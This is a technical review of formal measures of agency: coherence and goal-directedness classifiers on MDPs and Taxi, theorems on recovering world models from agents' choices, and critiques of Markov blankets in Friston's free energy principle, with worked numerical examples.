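Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 random deterministic MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had a self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. They drew sparse rewards, solved half of the MDPs for an optimal policy, and gave the other half random policies. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell the optimal policies from the random ones without any information about the rewards.

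The best single predictor was the number of self-loops the policy took, with more self-loops meaning lower coherence. The second best was the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visited, with more reachable states meaning higher coherence. The third was how long the policy took to enter a repeating loop. Combining predictors improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

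Xu, Ngo and Soto connect these results to earlier work on power-seeking by Alex Turner and colleagues, who define the POWER of a state as roughly the value an optimal agent can expect from it, averaged over random reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to favour states that keep more options open. Xu, Ngo and Soto take the match as some evidence that their measure captures something relevant to AI risk.

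The match is weak evidence, because both lines of work optimize for randomly drawn rewards, and the self-loop result follows almost directly from that. As in the two-state example, a far-sighted agent should stay in at most one state if it can reach that state from all the others. In an MDP with ten states and one self-loop per state, a random policy takes 2.5 self-loops on average and takes at most one only 24% of the time. At a discount of 0.9 the rule is only slightly less strict, and staying in both states of the two-state example has a coherence of about 0.12.

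Counting self-loops can also put policies in the wrong order. Suppose we fit a logistic regression to unlimited data from the two-state example, with the number of self-loops as its only input. Its output can only rise or only fall as that number increases, and here it falls. It estimates a coherence of about 2 for always moving, 0.9 for settling and 0.4 for staying in both. The true values are 1.17, 1.42 and 0, so the regression rates settling, the most coherent policy, as less coherent than the average random policy.

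In less structured environments, where each action leads to a random mixture of states, Xu, Ngo and Soto found little difference between optimal and random policies. They drew 10,000 reward functions, and the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, so they described the distribution as roughly uniform. This is plausible, since the future looks much the same whatever the agent does, and the best action depends mostly on the next reward. But if these MDPs also had about a million policies, 10,000 draws are too few to show that the distribution is roughly uniform. Even if half of the policies were never optimal, the most common one would usually appear only two or three times.

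A classifier also failed to distinguish policies optimized for sparse rewards from those optimized for dense ones. Xu, Ngo and Soto found this a little surprising, because each kind was easy to distinguish from random policies. But they also report that the two versions of coherence gave nearly equal results. If so, the ratio between them is close to 1 for every policy, and even a perfect classifier could do little better than guess.

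### Coherence without a prior

John Wentworth, who developed the theory of natural latents, proposed a definition that does without a distribution over rewards. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, he considers agents that care only about the final outcome and earn nothing along the way. The value of a state must then equal the value of the best state that the agent can reach in one step:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over all states s′ reachable from s.

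A policy is coherent if its choices fit some value function that satisfies this equation, apart from the trivial one that gives every state the same value. Suppose someone trades a carrot for a pizza, the pizza for a cookie and the cookie for the carrot. The value would have to rise with every trade and still end where it began, so the only value functions that fit are those that give all three the same value.

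A commenter made the same proposal on the post by Xu, Ngo and Soto. The first reply was that every policy fits some value function, so the test would exclude nothing. The commenter answered that this is true only if the agent can earn rewards at every step, because those rewards can account for any inconsistency. Wentworth's follow-up, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, likewise identifies zero reward at earlier steps as an essential assumption. It adds that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

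In the two-state example, always moving is incoherent, because an agent that leaves A must value B more and an agent that leaves B must value A more. Always staying is also incoherent, because staying in A requires valuing A more and staying in B requires valuing B more. Only the policies that settle in one state are coherent. This result agrees with the ratio for rewards on states but not with the ratio for rewards on transitions.

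Two more definitions came out of the same discussion. One participant added up the absolute values of the real parts of the eigenvalues of the policy's transition matrix, which indicate how fast the system settles down, and treated a lower total as more coherent. The total is 1 for a settling policy and 2 for the other two, so this measure agrees with Wentworth's here. The other suggestion was to reward the agent only for coming to rest in a state, and then ask three questions about the policy. Does it take the shortest path to wherever it ends up? Given any two resting places, does it always choose the same one unless the other is closer by some fixed number of steps? Do these choices rank all the resting places? The policy of staying in both states passes, because the agent is choosing the nearer of two about equally good places. It is reasonable to call this policy either coherent or incoherent,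 and the calculation only makes the disagreement easy to see.

Another comment in the thread pointed out a different weakness in Wentworth's definition. If an agent can never return to an earlier state and there is only one way to get from one state to another, its choices can never form a cycle, so every policy is coherent. A language model that writes text one word at a time meets both conditions, since each new word makes the text longer and no text can be produced in two ways. So every language model is coherent by this definition, whatever it writes.

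### Fifty taxis of each kind

In April 2024 the project moved on to Taxi, a standard reinforcement learning environment with 500 states and 6 actions. A taxi drives on a small grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four places. It gets a reward of 20 for a delivery, -10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and -1 for any other step.

Computing exactly optimal policies for many random rewards was no longer practical, so the researchers trained policies by Q-learning, which builds a table of estimated values for each action in each state by trial and error. They trained 50 policies on random rewards for final states only and 50 on random rewards everywhere, with 1,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) for each. They then trained classifiers to tell the two classes apart. The best had a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Their preferred type of network, which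 uses the environment's graph of states and actions, reached a loss that low in about one in eight training runs, and they used only the successful ones.

They tried the successful classifiers on three groups of hand-picked policies. The first group had learned the normal Taxi task almost perfectly. The second added a search over future moves, and they expected it to look at least as coherent as the first. For the third, they switched 70 to 80 actions in the trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which makes a policy incoherent by Wentworth's definition. The scores matched their expectations, which they took as evidence that the classifiers were identifying the right property.

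The results could have contradicted the researchers' intuitions, so the agreement is some evidence for the measure. But those intuitions could also have accommodated a different result. The researchers expected good Taxi policies to resemble those trained on sparse rewards because Taxi's own reward is "somewhat sparse". Every step in Taxi carries a reward or penalty, however, and the reward seems sparse only because a delivery's reward is much larger than a move's penalty. If the policies had resembled those trained on dense rewards, that would have been easy to explain too. A classifier that had only learned to detect loops would also have given the damaged policies a low score, without measuring anything else about goals.

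The measure also became less reliable when agents trained for a long time. On the Taxi task, the score rose with training at first, as the researchers had hoped, but began to fall after about 10,000 episodes, even though the agents had not become less competent. The researchers concluded that the classifier did not generalize to policies trained for much longer than its examples, and worried that measuring a system's coherence might take about as much computation as training it.

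They also tried CartPole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, but the method failed. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the cart almost never returns to exactly the same state. Sampling rewards for individual states then amounts to giving a random reward at every step, and the method can't distinguish the sparse and dense versions. Dividing the states into a finite number of cells might fix this, but the choice of cell size would also affect the score.

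### The Taxi test repeated

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) reran the Taxi experiment but changed the setup to use random rewards on 1% of all states for the sparse class, 10,000 training episodes per policy, and a group of 40 classifiers for scoring. Most of the earlier agreement with intuition disappeared.

Policies trained on the normal Taxi task now looked strongly like products of dense rewards. Xu and Rivera explain that a taxi can collect its large reward only once, while a policy trained on random sparse rewards can collect them repeatedly. That may be true, but the opposite result could have been explained after the fact too. When they put rewards on 10% of states instead of 1%, all the test policies looked considerably more like products of sparse rewards.

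The score for normal Taxi policies also stayed near zero however long they trained. Xu and Rivera take this as a sign that classifiers trained on briefly trained policies still work on policies trained for longer. But a classifier that gave every Taxi policy the same score would also pass this test.

The damaged policies no longer scored lower than the originals. Xu and Rivera then altered the policies more drastically by swapping actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north wherever it had driven south, and east wherever it had driven west. The score still did not change. The swap did not affect how often the taxi stayed in place, and Xu and Rivera suspected that the classifiers were responding to something like this frequency. In another test, they replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi in place with arbitrary moves, and a classifier that compared dense-reward policies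 with random ones scored these policies higher than the originals.

This was a good check because it isolated one feature and could have ruled out the suspicion about the classifier. Xu and Rivera nevertheless write in their main text that the classifiers "properly measure a consistent property that is goal-directedness". In an appendix they call the Taxi results inconclusive, which is closer to what they found.

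They also wondered whether Wentworth's definition was at fault. To test it, they trained a Taxi agent and tracked the average difference between the estimated value of an action and the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The difference should approach zero for an agent that pursues only distant outcomes, but it grew during training. They concluded that Wentworth's condition might be too strong.

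The difference between an action's value and the discounted value of the best next action had to grow during training. It starts at zero if the table starts with zeros, as is usual. Q-learning then pushes the action's value toward the immediate reward plus the discounted next value, so the difference approaches the size of the immediate reward, which is 1 for an ordinary move and 10 for an illegal pickup. The experiment therefore confirmed that Taxi gives a reward or penalty at every step, a condition that Wentworth's definition rules out from the start.

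The Taxi tests did not change the definition of coherence, because they tested only an approximation of it. They used trained policies in place of optimal ones and a classifier in place of the ratio, so when a result looks wrong, either substitution could be the cause. A more direct test would use MDPs with few enough policies to calculate every ratio exactly, and compare those ratios with the classifier's estimates.

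### Training signals and self-prediction

Xu and Rivera also tried to extend the idea to language models. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, which served as the dense reward, and others learned from a single random token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could still separate the two kinds among models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models that learned from ten tokens in between. But all of these models learned to predict the next token and differed only in how much of each text they learned from. The classifier therefore detected an effect of the training method, and nobody has shown that this effect is related to pursuing goals. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it may be specific to their training procedure.

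Later work has mostly used other methods. Everitt and colleagues don't need a prior over rewards because they tell the model its task, but their method can't reveal a goal that nobody gave the model.

*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) uses "incoherent" for a mismatch between a policy and its own later behaviour. Suppose we train a model on random attempts at a task and then ask it for the actions typical of successful ones. At each step it favours actions that would lead to success if the later choices were as random as those in the data, but the model will make those choices itself, and better than random. If a forest path leads to success whatever the next move, and a ridge path does so after only one of four equally likely next moves, the model takes the ridge one time in five. Both paths are equally safe for it, though, because after taking the ridge it would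 always choose the right next move.

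## World models: recovering the environment from an agent's choices

When we measure coherence and goal-directedness, we start from a known environment and ask about the goal. If we know the goal instead, we can use a policy to learn about the environment. For example, if a competent robot turns left every time somebody sends it to the charger, the charger is probably on the left.

Some theorists go much further, arguing that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. The dispute is hard to settle while people use "world model" in several senses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous". *General agents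 contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) narrowly defines a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

### The theorem

The environment is an MDP without rewards, with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees its current state and follows a deterministic rule that gives an action for each history and goal.

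A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and turning on the dishwasher in the next step, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a limit on its regret. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

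√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The limit tightens as the agent improves or handles deeper goals. Even an agent with regret close to 1 reveals an accurate model if it maintains that regret on deep enough goals.

### One query, step by step

Suppose the robot is back in its corridor of three cells, with no charger. A worn motor means that moving right from the middle cell works only 30% of the time, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. All other moves work. The robot starts in the left end cell, and an observer who doesn't know the 30% figure offers it a choice of two tasks:

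- Open with a move to the right, then make ten attempts to move right from the middle cell and succeed at most k times.
- Open with a move to the left, then make the same ten attempts and succeed more than k times.

The opening move only commits the robot to one task. It has no effect on the attempts, because the robot has unlimited time to reach the middle cell. The observer repeats the question with larger values of k.

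| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Left |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Left |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Left |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Right |

The smallest k at which an optimal robot opens to the right is 3. The observer subtracts one half from k and divides by the number of attempts, 10, to get an estimate of 0.25. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. To recover the whole model, the observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state.

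A robot with a regret of up to 0.4 may choose the worse task if that task's chance of success is at least 60% of the better task's. So the robot cannot open to the right at k = 1, may do so at k = 2, where the ratio is 62%, and must do so at k = 3. The estimate is therefore 0.15 or 0.25.

The goals in these queries are peculiar. With ten attempts, the agent chooses between 1,024 sequences of successes and failures in each query, and choosing well means judging whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that this class of goals feels unnatural. Richens and colleagues can reply that the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and that other sets would probably work too.

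Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, supports this reply. He proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as 35 successes in a row or 100 failures in a row, and that with these goals the error shrinks faster as depth grows. In the corridor, however, 100 failures in a row happen about three times in 10¹⁶ tries, and 35 successes in a row are rarer still. Richens and colleagues prefer to assume competence because people can measure it, but nobody could measure an agent's competence at such goals by watching it try.

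Cifuentes also allows agents to choose at random. His proof then requires regret below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin for its first move still has at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer learns nothing from its choice. In his worked example, the true probability is 0.35, there are 20 attempts and regret is at most 0.2, so the estimate can be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

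### Agents that break the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of 11 amounts of training, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They queried each agent with goals of a maximum depth between 10 and 600, using a simplified procedure with two alternatives per goal.

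Every agent had a model by construction, since it learned transition probabilities from its training steps and planned with them. The procedure used only the agent's choices, not this model. The last column of the table gives the average error we would expect from counting transitions in the same amount of data, if each action had five equally likely outcomes and training covered all states and actions evenly.

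| Training steps | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 | Expected error from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

Asking deeper questions reduces the error at first, but beyond a depth of about 50 it hardly changes. If the reported averages cover only outcomes that can occur, the remaining error is close to the error from counting. This is probably because the procedure recovers the agent's own model almost exactly, including its mistakes.

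The agents did not satisfy the theorem's assumption. At every amount of training and every depth, each had a regret of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But even a small error in an agent's model can produce a regret close to 1, because the relative error grows when a probability is multiplied by itself dozens of times. Suppose the corridor robot's model puts the chance of moving right at 0.35 instead of 0.3. Given a choice between aiming for 35 successes in a row and aiming for 100 failures in a row, the robot chooses the successes, and its regret is 0.998.

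The experiment tested the procedure outside the theorem's assumption, where it could have failed, and the procedure still worked. Richens and colleagues conclude that it works as long as the agent's average regret on deep goals is fairly low. An experiment that satisfied the assumption would have taught us little, because the theorem already guarantees the result there and a large error could only have exposed a bug or a faulty proof.

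That conclusion is too general. Suppose a robot answers all the questions about 100 attempts correctly except the one for k = 1, where it wrongly opens to the right. Its average regret over the values of k from 1 to 100 is 0.01. But the procedure stops at the first switch, so the observer estimates the probability at 0.005 instead of 0.295. An observer who asked all the questions and chose the threshold that best fit the answers would hardly be affected by the error.

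The tested agents could not make an isolated mistake of this kind, because each answered every question from a single set of probabilities. A stronger test would use agents trained directly on many goals without an explicit model. Their answers might not fit a single set, and the dispute with Brooks is about such agents.

### How much one optimal policy reveals

The general-agents theorem assumes an agent that can pursue many goals. Harwood and his colleagues consider an agent with only one. They ask how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from seeing a policy that is optimal there for a known reward. The environment has n states and m actions, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment for any reward that isn't the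 same in every state. This holds whether the agent maximizes total reward over a fixed time, discounted reward or long-run average reward.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of actions in the states where two policies differ turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where the other is. Swapping does not change volumes in the space of environments, and ties between policies occupy no volume, so each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is optimal in an equal share of that space. Learning which policy is optimal therefore shrinks the space of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which provides n log₂ m bits of information.

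A case with two states and two actions is small enough to check by hand. Suppose only state B has a reward. The environment then has four unknown probabilities, one for being in B next after each action in each state. The optimal policy always takes the action more likely to lead to B, so it shows which of the two probabilities is larger in each state, which gives 2 bits in total. The observer's best estimate of the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for each action the policy takes and falls to 1/3 for each action it avoids. The observer still learns little about each probability, since its standard deviation only falls from 0.29 to 0.24. With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment, an optimal policy provides 46.4 bits about 1,900 unknown numbers.

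The observer also has to know the reward. If the reward is equally likely to be in A or B, the policy in the small example provides only 1 bit of information, because the observer can't tell whether the agent is seeking B or avoiding it. If rewards can depend on actions, then in every environment, every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward.

The formula also applies to an agent that cares only about the next step, if it might start in any state. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that are optimal for every goal concerning the next state. It shows that no procedure can put any limit on a transition probability from such an agent's choices, because all actions might have the same effects, and then every policy would be optimal whatever those effects were. Harwood and colleagues can ignore such environments because they have zero volume. The two results are compatible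 because a comparison between actions can change an observer's expectations without ruling out any value for either action's transition probability.

### Recoverable and represented models

None of this shows that the agent has a model in the ordinary sense. The corridor robot could pass the test with a stored list of answers: left for k = 0, 1 and 2, and right from 3 upward. An observer can work out a probability from this list, but the robot might be unable to use it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limitation. They claim that the policy encodes a model, but make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or about what the agent knows. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled their conference paper *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need", provided it means only that the information is present in the policy.

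Cifuentes gives a more extreme example, in which all states look identical to the agent. His version of the theorem still applies, because it covers environments where the agent cannot see which state it is in. The best strategy for the query goals is to choose an opening move and then wander at random, since the agent will eventually make all the required attempts, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. Only the opening move depends on the transition probability, and an agent that never observes its state could not have learned that probability from its own experience. Cifuentes attributes this odd result to goals that refer to the true states, and notes that an agent with goals about its observations might not need to know the underlying environment. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. In Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily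 Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, the recovered model predicts observations, and the agent's environment can be reset to allow repeated queries.

Richens and colleagues have a partial reply. An agent's internal activity determines its policy, so any information in the policy must also be in that activity. This rules out an agent that is competent at all the goals but has no information about the probabilities. They also distinguish their theorem from the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which many people cite as proof that a good controller must model what it controls. They argue that the earlier theorem shows only that such a controller acts deterministically, and a controller that always took the same action would meet that condition.

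Researchers can look for a represented model more directly by altering an agent's internal activity and checking whether its choices change accordingly, as Arghal and colleagues did with the map they decoded from a language model. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circularity, because expecting consistent changes already assumes that the agent has something like a causal model. Their own procedure can recover an agent's subjective model, assuming the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model, but this also assumes that the model exists.

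A change in the environment would distinguish the two kinds of robot without any such assumption. Suppose somebody repairs the motor, and the robot finds after a few moves that it now gets from the middle cell to the right almost every time. A robot that plans with a transition probability can update that number and change its answers to every question that depends on it, while a robot with a stored list of answers has to relearn them one by one.

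## Markov blankets: looking for boundaries in simulated physics

All the measures so far require somebody to specify where the agent ends and its environment begins. This was easy in the corridor, because the robot's move and the charger's side were separate variables. A cell in a pond isn't already divided into variables like this. Some theorists hope to find its boundary in the statistics of the physical process, using a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. In the corridor, the lamp was a Markov blanket between the charger's side and the robot's move.

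The term "Markov blanket" comes from Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of random variables with arrows from causes to effects. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group is included because knowing a shared effect can make independent causes dependent. For example, if either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn and we know that the lawn is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on.

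Pearl used blankets to identify which variables matter for an inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made them part of a theory of life, the free energy principle, according to which anything that persists will appear to model its surroundings and act to stay in its usual states. The theory requires a boundary between the thing and its surroundings, which the blanket provides. The blanket has sensory variables, which the outside influences, and active variables, through which the inside influences the outside. *Multiscale integration* calls the blanket an "existential boundary" and identifies a cell's blanket with its outer membrane.

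### A soup of 128 particles

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argues that lifelike organization is almost inevitable in any random system that has a Markov blanket and whose long-run averages converge. It also argues that short-range forces make blankets almost inevitable, because distant parts of a system can then affect each other only through what lies between them. To illustrate this, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles.

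Each particle has a position and three quantities that stand for its chemical or electrical state. These quantities follow the chaotic Lorenz equations, at a speed that differs between particles. Each particle's chemistry also responds to that of its neighbours. Particles repel one another strongly at short range and attract one another weakly if their chemical states are similar. A pull toward the centre keeps them together. Friston picked a third of the particles at random and stopped their chemistry from affecting any others.

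After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston listed the pairs of particles that had been close enough to interact at any time in the last 256 seconds. He ranked the particles by how densely they were connected and took the top eight as the inside. He then used Pearl's rule to find the blanket, which consists of the inside particles' causes, their effects and the other causes of those effects. With eight particles inside and 82 outside, 38 of the 128 are left for the blanket. In Friston's picture of the result, the eight inner particles sit close together and the blanket surrounds them like a membrane.

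This procedure was almost certain to find a blanket, because any eight particles in a crowd have neighbours, and the rule labels those neighbours a blanket. If forces are short-range and the eight are close together, the neighbours will surround them. The statistical definition requires the inside and the outside to be independent given the blanket, but Friston did not report testing this. He found it interesting that no run put a particle with blocked chemistry on the inside, but his ranking makes such particles unlikely to be placed there, since it counts connections in both directions and they have no outgoing ones.

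Friston's test of whether the inside represents the outside could have failed. He used the chemical activity of the inner particles to predict the movement of each outer one, then repeated the analysis with the outer movements reversed in time. For five of the 82 outer particles, the prediction was better than the best one in the reversed data. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the probability of six or more such particles if each has a chance of 1 in 82. For five or more it is 0.0034, and both figures assume that the particles move independently. The correlation is probably real, but we would expect some correlation between groups of particles that keep interacting. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* likewise takes the simulation to show that an animal is physically coupled to its environment directly, and that its blanket need not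 shut it off.

Friston also blocked the chemistry of the active, sensory or inner particles. Each time the structure fell apart, which he took as evidence that it normally maintains itself. But the particles he had blocked at the start had all ended up at the edge of the soup, so blocking any central group might scatter it, whether or not it belonged to a blanket. Blocking an arbitrary group for comparison would have tested this.

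### Three variables in a row

Friston's argument depends on the step from "no direct interaction" to "independent given what lies between". We can test this step with three variables: an outside O, a boundary B and an inside I. Each decays toward zero at rate 1 while random noise keeps disturbing it. Influence runs one way, from O to B and from B to I:

dO/dt = −O + noise
dB/dt = −B + O + noise
dI/dt = −I + B + noise.

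The three noise terms are independent, and we scale them so that a variable with no incoming influence has a variance of 1. The variances and covariances eventually stop changing, so we can solve for them one at a time. For example, the covariance of O and B shrinks at rate 2, because both variables decay, and grows at a rate equal to the variance of O, which is 1, so it settles at 1/2. The same method gives 3/2 for the variance of B, 1/4 for the covariance of O and I, and 7/8 for the covariance of B and I.

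For variables like these, the covariance of O and I given B is

Cov(O, I) − Cov(O, B) × Cov(B, I) / Var(B) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8)/(3/2) = −1/24.

If B were a blanket, the answer would be 0. The inside and the outside never interact directly, but knowing the boundary's present state does not make them independent, because the inside also depends on the boundary's past. Suppose we know B and then learn that O is high. A high O pushes B up, so B has probably been rising and was lower a moment ago. The inside has been following those lower values, so it is probably lower too.

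The leak is small, with a correlation of −0.04 between O and I given B, but it grows as the influences get stronger. If both influences have strength k instead of 1, the covariance given B is −k⁴/(16 + 8k²). At k = 2, the covariance is −1/3 and the correlation is −0.21.

Now let influence run both ways, so that O and B affect each other with strength k, as do B and I. The covariance given B is then exactly zero. In this symmetric case, the probability of a state falls exponentially with

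(O² + B² + I²)/2 − k(OB + BI),

which has no term that contains both O and I. If we fix B, the expression splits into a part for O and a part for I, so the two are independent. The result holds for every strength below about 0.71, beyond which the variables grow without limit. A theorist who happened to test only symmetric systems would conclude that the absence of direct interaction always gives a blanket.

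### Two definitions of a blanket

Friston's 2013 paper defines the Markov blanket by the influences between variables, while some later papers define it by independence in the long-run distribution. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove with small linear systems that neither definition implies the other.

Each system has four variables, one each for the outside, the sensory part, the active part and the inside. The sensory and active parts form the blanket. In one system, every influence that Friston's definition allows has a strength of −2/3, and all the others are zero. The statistical definition requires the inside-outside entry of the inverse covariance matrix to be 0, but it is −12/85, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.15 given the blanket. In another system, the allowed influences have a strength of −1/2 and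 the forbidden ones a strength of about −0.08. The inside and the outside influence each other directly, but they are exactly independent given the blanket. This requires precise tuning, because the two kinds of influence have to cancel.

Biehl and colleagues also test Friston's claim that the inside encodes a belief about the outside. In his free energy lemma, Friston claims there is always a probability distribution over outside states, set by the inside state alone, such that the inside and active variables appear to minimize free energy. Free energy here measures how badly the distribution explains the variables on the near side of the boundary. In one counterexample, the outside follows the active variable, and the sensory and inside variables are connected to nothing. This system satisfies both definitions of a blanket, but the best guess about the outside depends on the active variable,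 and a distribution set by the inside alone cannot change with that variable.

Even where the lemma holds, the belief can be badly wrong, because the lemma doesn't limit its KL divergence from the correct distribution. For example, the four variables could be in a row, with symmetric influences of strength 1/2 between neighbours. If the sensory variable is at 0, the outside is centred on 0 too. A "belief" that is always centred on 10 still satisfies the lemma, but its KL divergence from the correct distribution is then 50 nats.

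Newer versions of the theory define the belief using the most likely inside state for a given blanket state, rather than the actual inside state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples to the lemma do not apply to this definition. However, they point out that the blanket state alone determines the most likely inside state, so it is unclear in what sense the inside holds the belief.

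### Circulation and the defence

Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2022) examined a loop that Friston had presented as a general source of blankets. In its simplest form, the outside affects the sensory variable, which affects the inside, which affects the active variable, which affects the outside again. They showed that such a loop can produce correlations between variables that do not interact directly, so it does not guarantee a blanket. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) extends the criticism to two standard models of non-equilibrium systems.

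A test of the loop can also easily miss the exception, because the most natural way to program it gives all four influences the same strength. If that strength is 1/2, the inside and the outside are exactly independent given the other two variables, and the same is true at any equal strength low enough for the system to settle. If we double only the influence of the outside on the sensory variable, from 1/2 to 1, the conditional covariance between the inside and the outside becomes about −0.015. In the robot example, using a single reliability setting for both sides hid the exception in the same way.

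Heins and Da Costa (2022) reply to Aguilera and his colleagues in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They accept that sparse coupling, the absence of many direct influences, does not guarantee a blanket, and they work out what else is needed. A system's average motion has one part that moves toward more probable states and another that circulates among equally probable ones. Symmetric systems have no circulation, but the one-way chain has circulation between every pair of variables, including O and I, which never interact.

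Heins and Da Costa prove that sparse coupling gives a blanket if no circulation links different variables. A weaker condition is also enough. No circulation can link the inside and active variables to the outside and sensory variables, and certain products of the remaining circulation terms and statistical dependencies must be zero. The proof assumes that the long-run distribution is Gaussian. For nonlinear systems, apart from special cases, it also assumes that the circulation between two variables doesn't depend on any third variable.

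In Lakatos's terms this is lemma-incorporation, because the counterexamples revealed the argument's missing assumption. The condition explains why symmetric systems behave well. It is less useful for finding blankets. In a linear system, calculating the circulation takes about as much work as calculating the covariances, which already show whether there is a blanket. Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to check whether realistic models satisfy the condition.

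They also argue that blankets should be common in large systems. Each relevant product is found by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If each variable interacts with only a few others, both lists are mostly zeros and rarely have nonzero entries in the same place, so the sum is usually zero. Suppose each list has 1,000 entries. With ten nonzero entries each in random places, the lists have no overlap about 90% of the time, but with a hundred each they almost always overlap. The argument therefore needs the number of interactions per variable to stay small as the system grows. The places are also not random if interactions are local. An inside variable and an outside variable that interact with the same part of the boundary will both have nonzero entries there, and these are the pairs for which a blanket matters most.

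*One person's modus ponens* (2022) uses a similar result against critics who held that some interesting systems have no blanket. It reports that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. However, these blankets are "soft" and may leak. A "blanket index" measures the leak, and only a blanket with an index of zero meets the original definition. The critics and the defender could both be right, since they use different definitions.

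### Knowing the boundary's whole history

Defenders made a larger change by applying the definition to histories, so that the inside and the outside must be independent given everything that happens at the boundary over time. The one-way chain now satisfies the definition, because its inside responds only to the boundary and its own noise. Anyone who knows the boundary's full history learns nothing more about the inside from the outside.

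Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, say that this kind of independence follows whenever the inside and the outside do not interact directly. The claim is false when the boundary responds to both sides at once, which their equations allow. The reason is the same as with the lawn and the sprinkler. In the symmetric row of three variables, either the outside or the inside can cause a sudden rise in the boundary, so once we see a rise, learning that the outside was high makes a high inside less likely. At a strength of 1/2, the covariance between the inside and the outside, given the boundary's entire history, is about −0.09.

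| System | Covariance given the boundary's present state | Covariance given its whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a row, one-way, strength 1 | −1/24 | 0 |
| Three in a row, symmetric, strength 1/2 | 0 | about −0.09 |
| Four in a row, symmetric, strength 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop of four, all strengths 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop of four, one strength doubled | about −0.015 | 0 |

The two versions of the definition therefore give opposite results for the three-variable systems. The version based on histories works for the four-variable systems because each boundary variable responds directly to the inside or the outside, but not both. Friston's division of the blanket into sensory and active variables ensures this, so the division is a necessary assumption, not just a way to label the parts.

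### Boundaries for agents

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch used a similar idea in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* to define the boundary of a living system. He wanted a definition useful for AI alignment, and called the result an approximate directed Markov blanket. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* describes the hope that an AI system could detect the blankets of the beings we want it to respect and avoid breaching them.

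Critch divides the world at each time step into the viscera V (the inside), an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and the environment E. Infiltration is the information that the environment gives about the next state of the viscera and the active boundary, beyond what the present state of the organism already gives:

I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P),

where V′ and A′ are the values one step later. Exfiltration is the corresponding flow outward. A good boundary keeps both low, though not necessarily at zero.

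In a discrete-time version of the one-way chain, both are exactly zero, because the next state of the inside depends only on the present states of the inside and boundary. Critch's definition therefore avoids the −1/24, since it concerns influence from one step to the next rather than correlations at a single moment.

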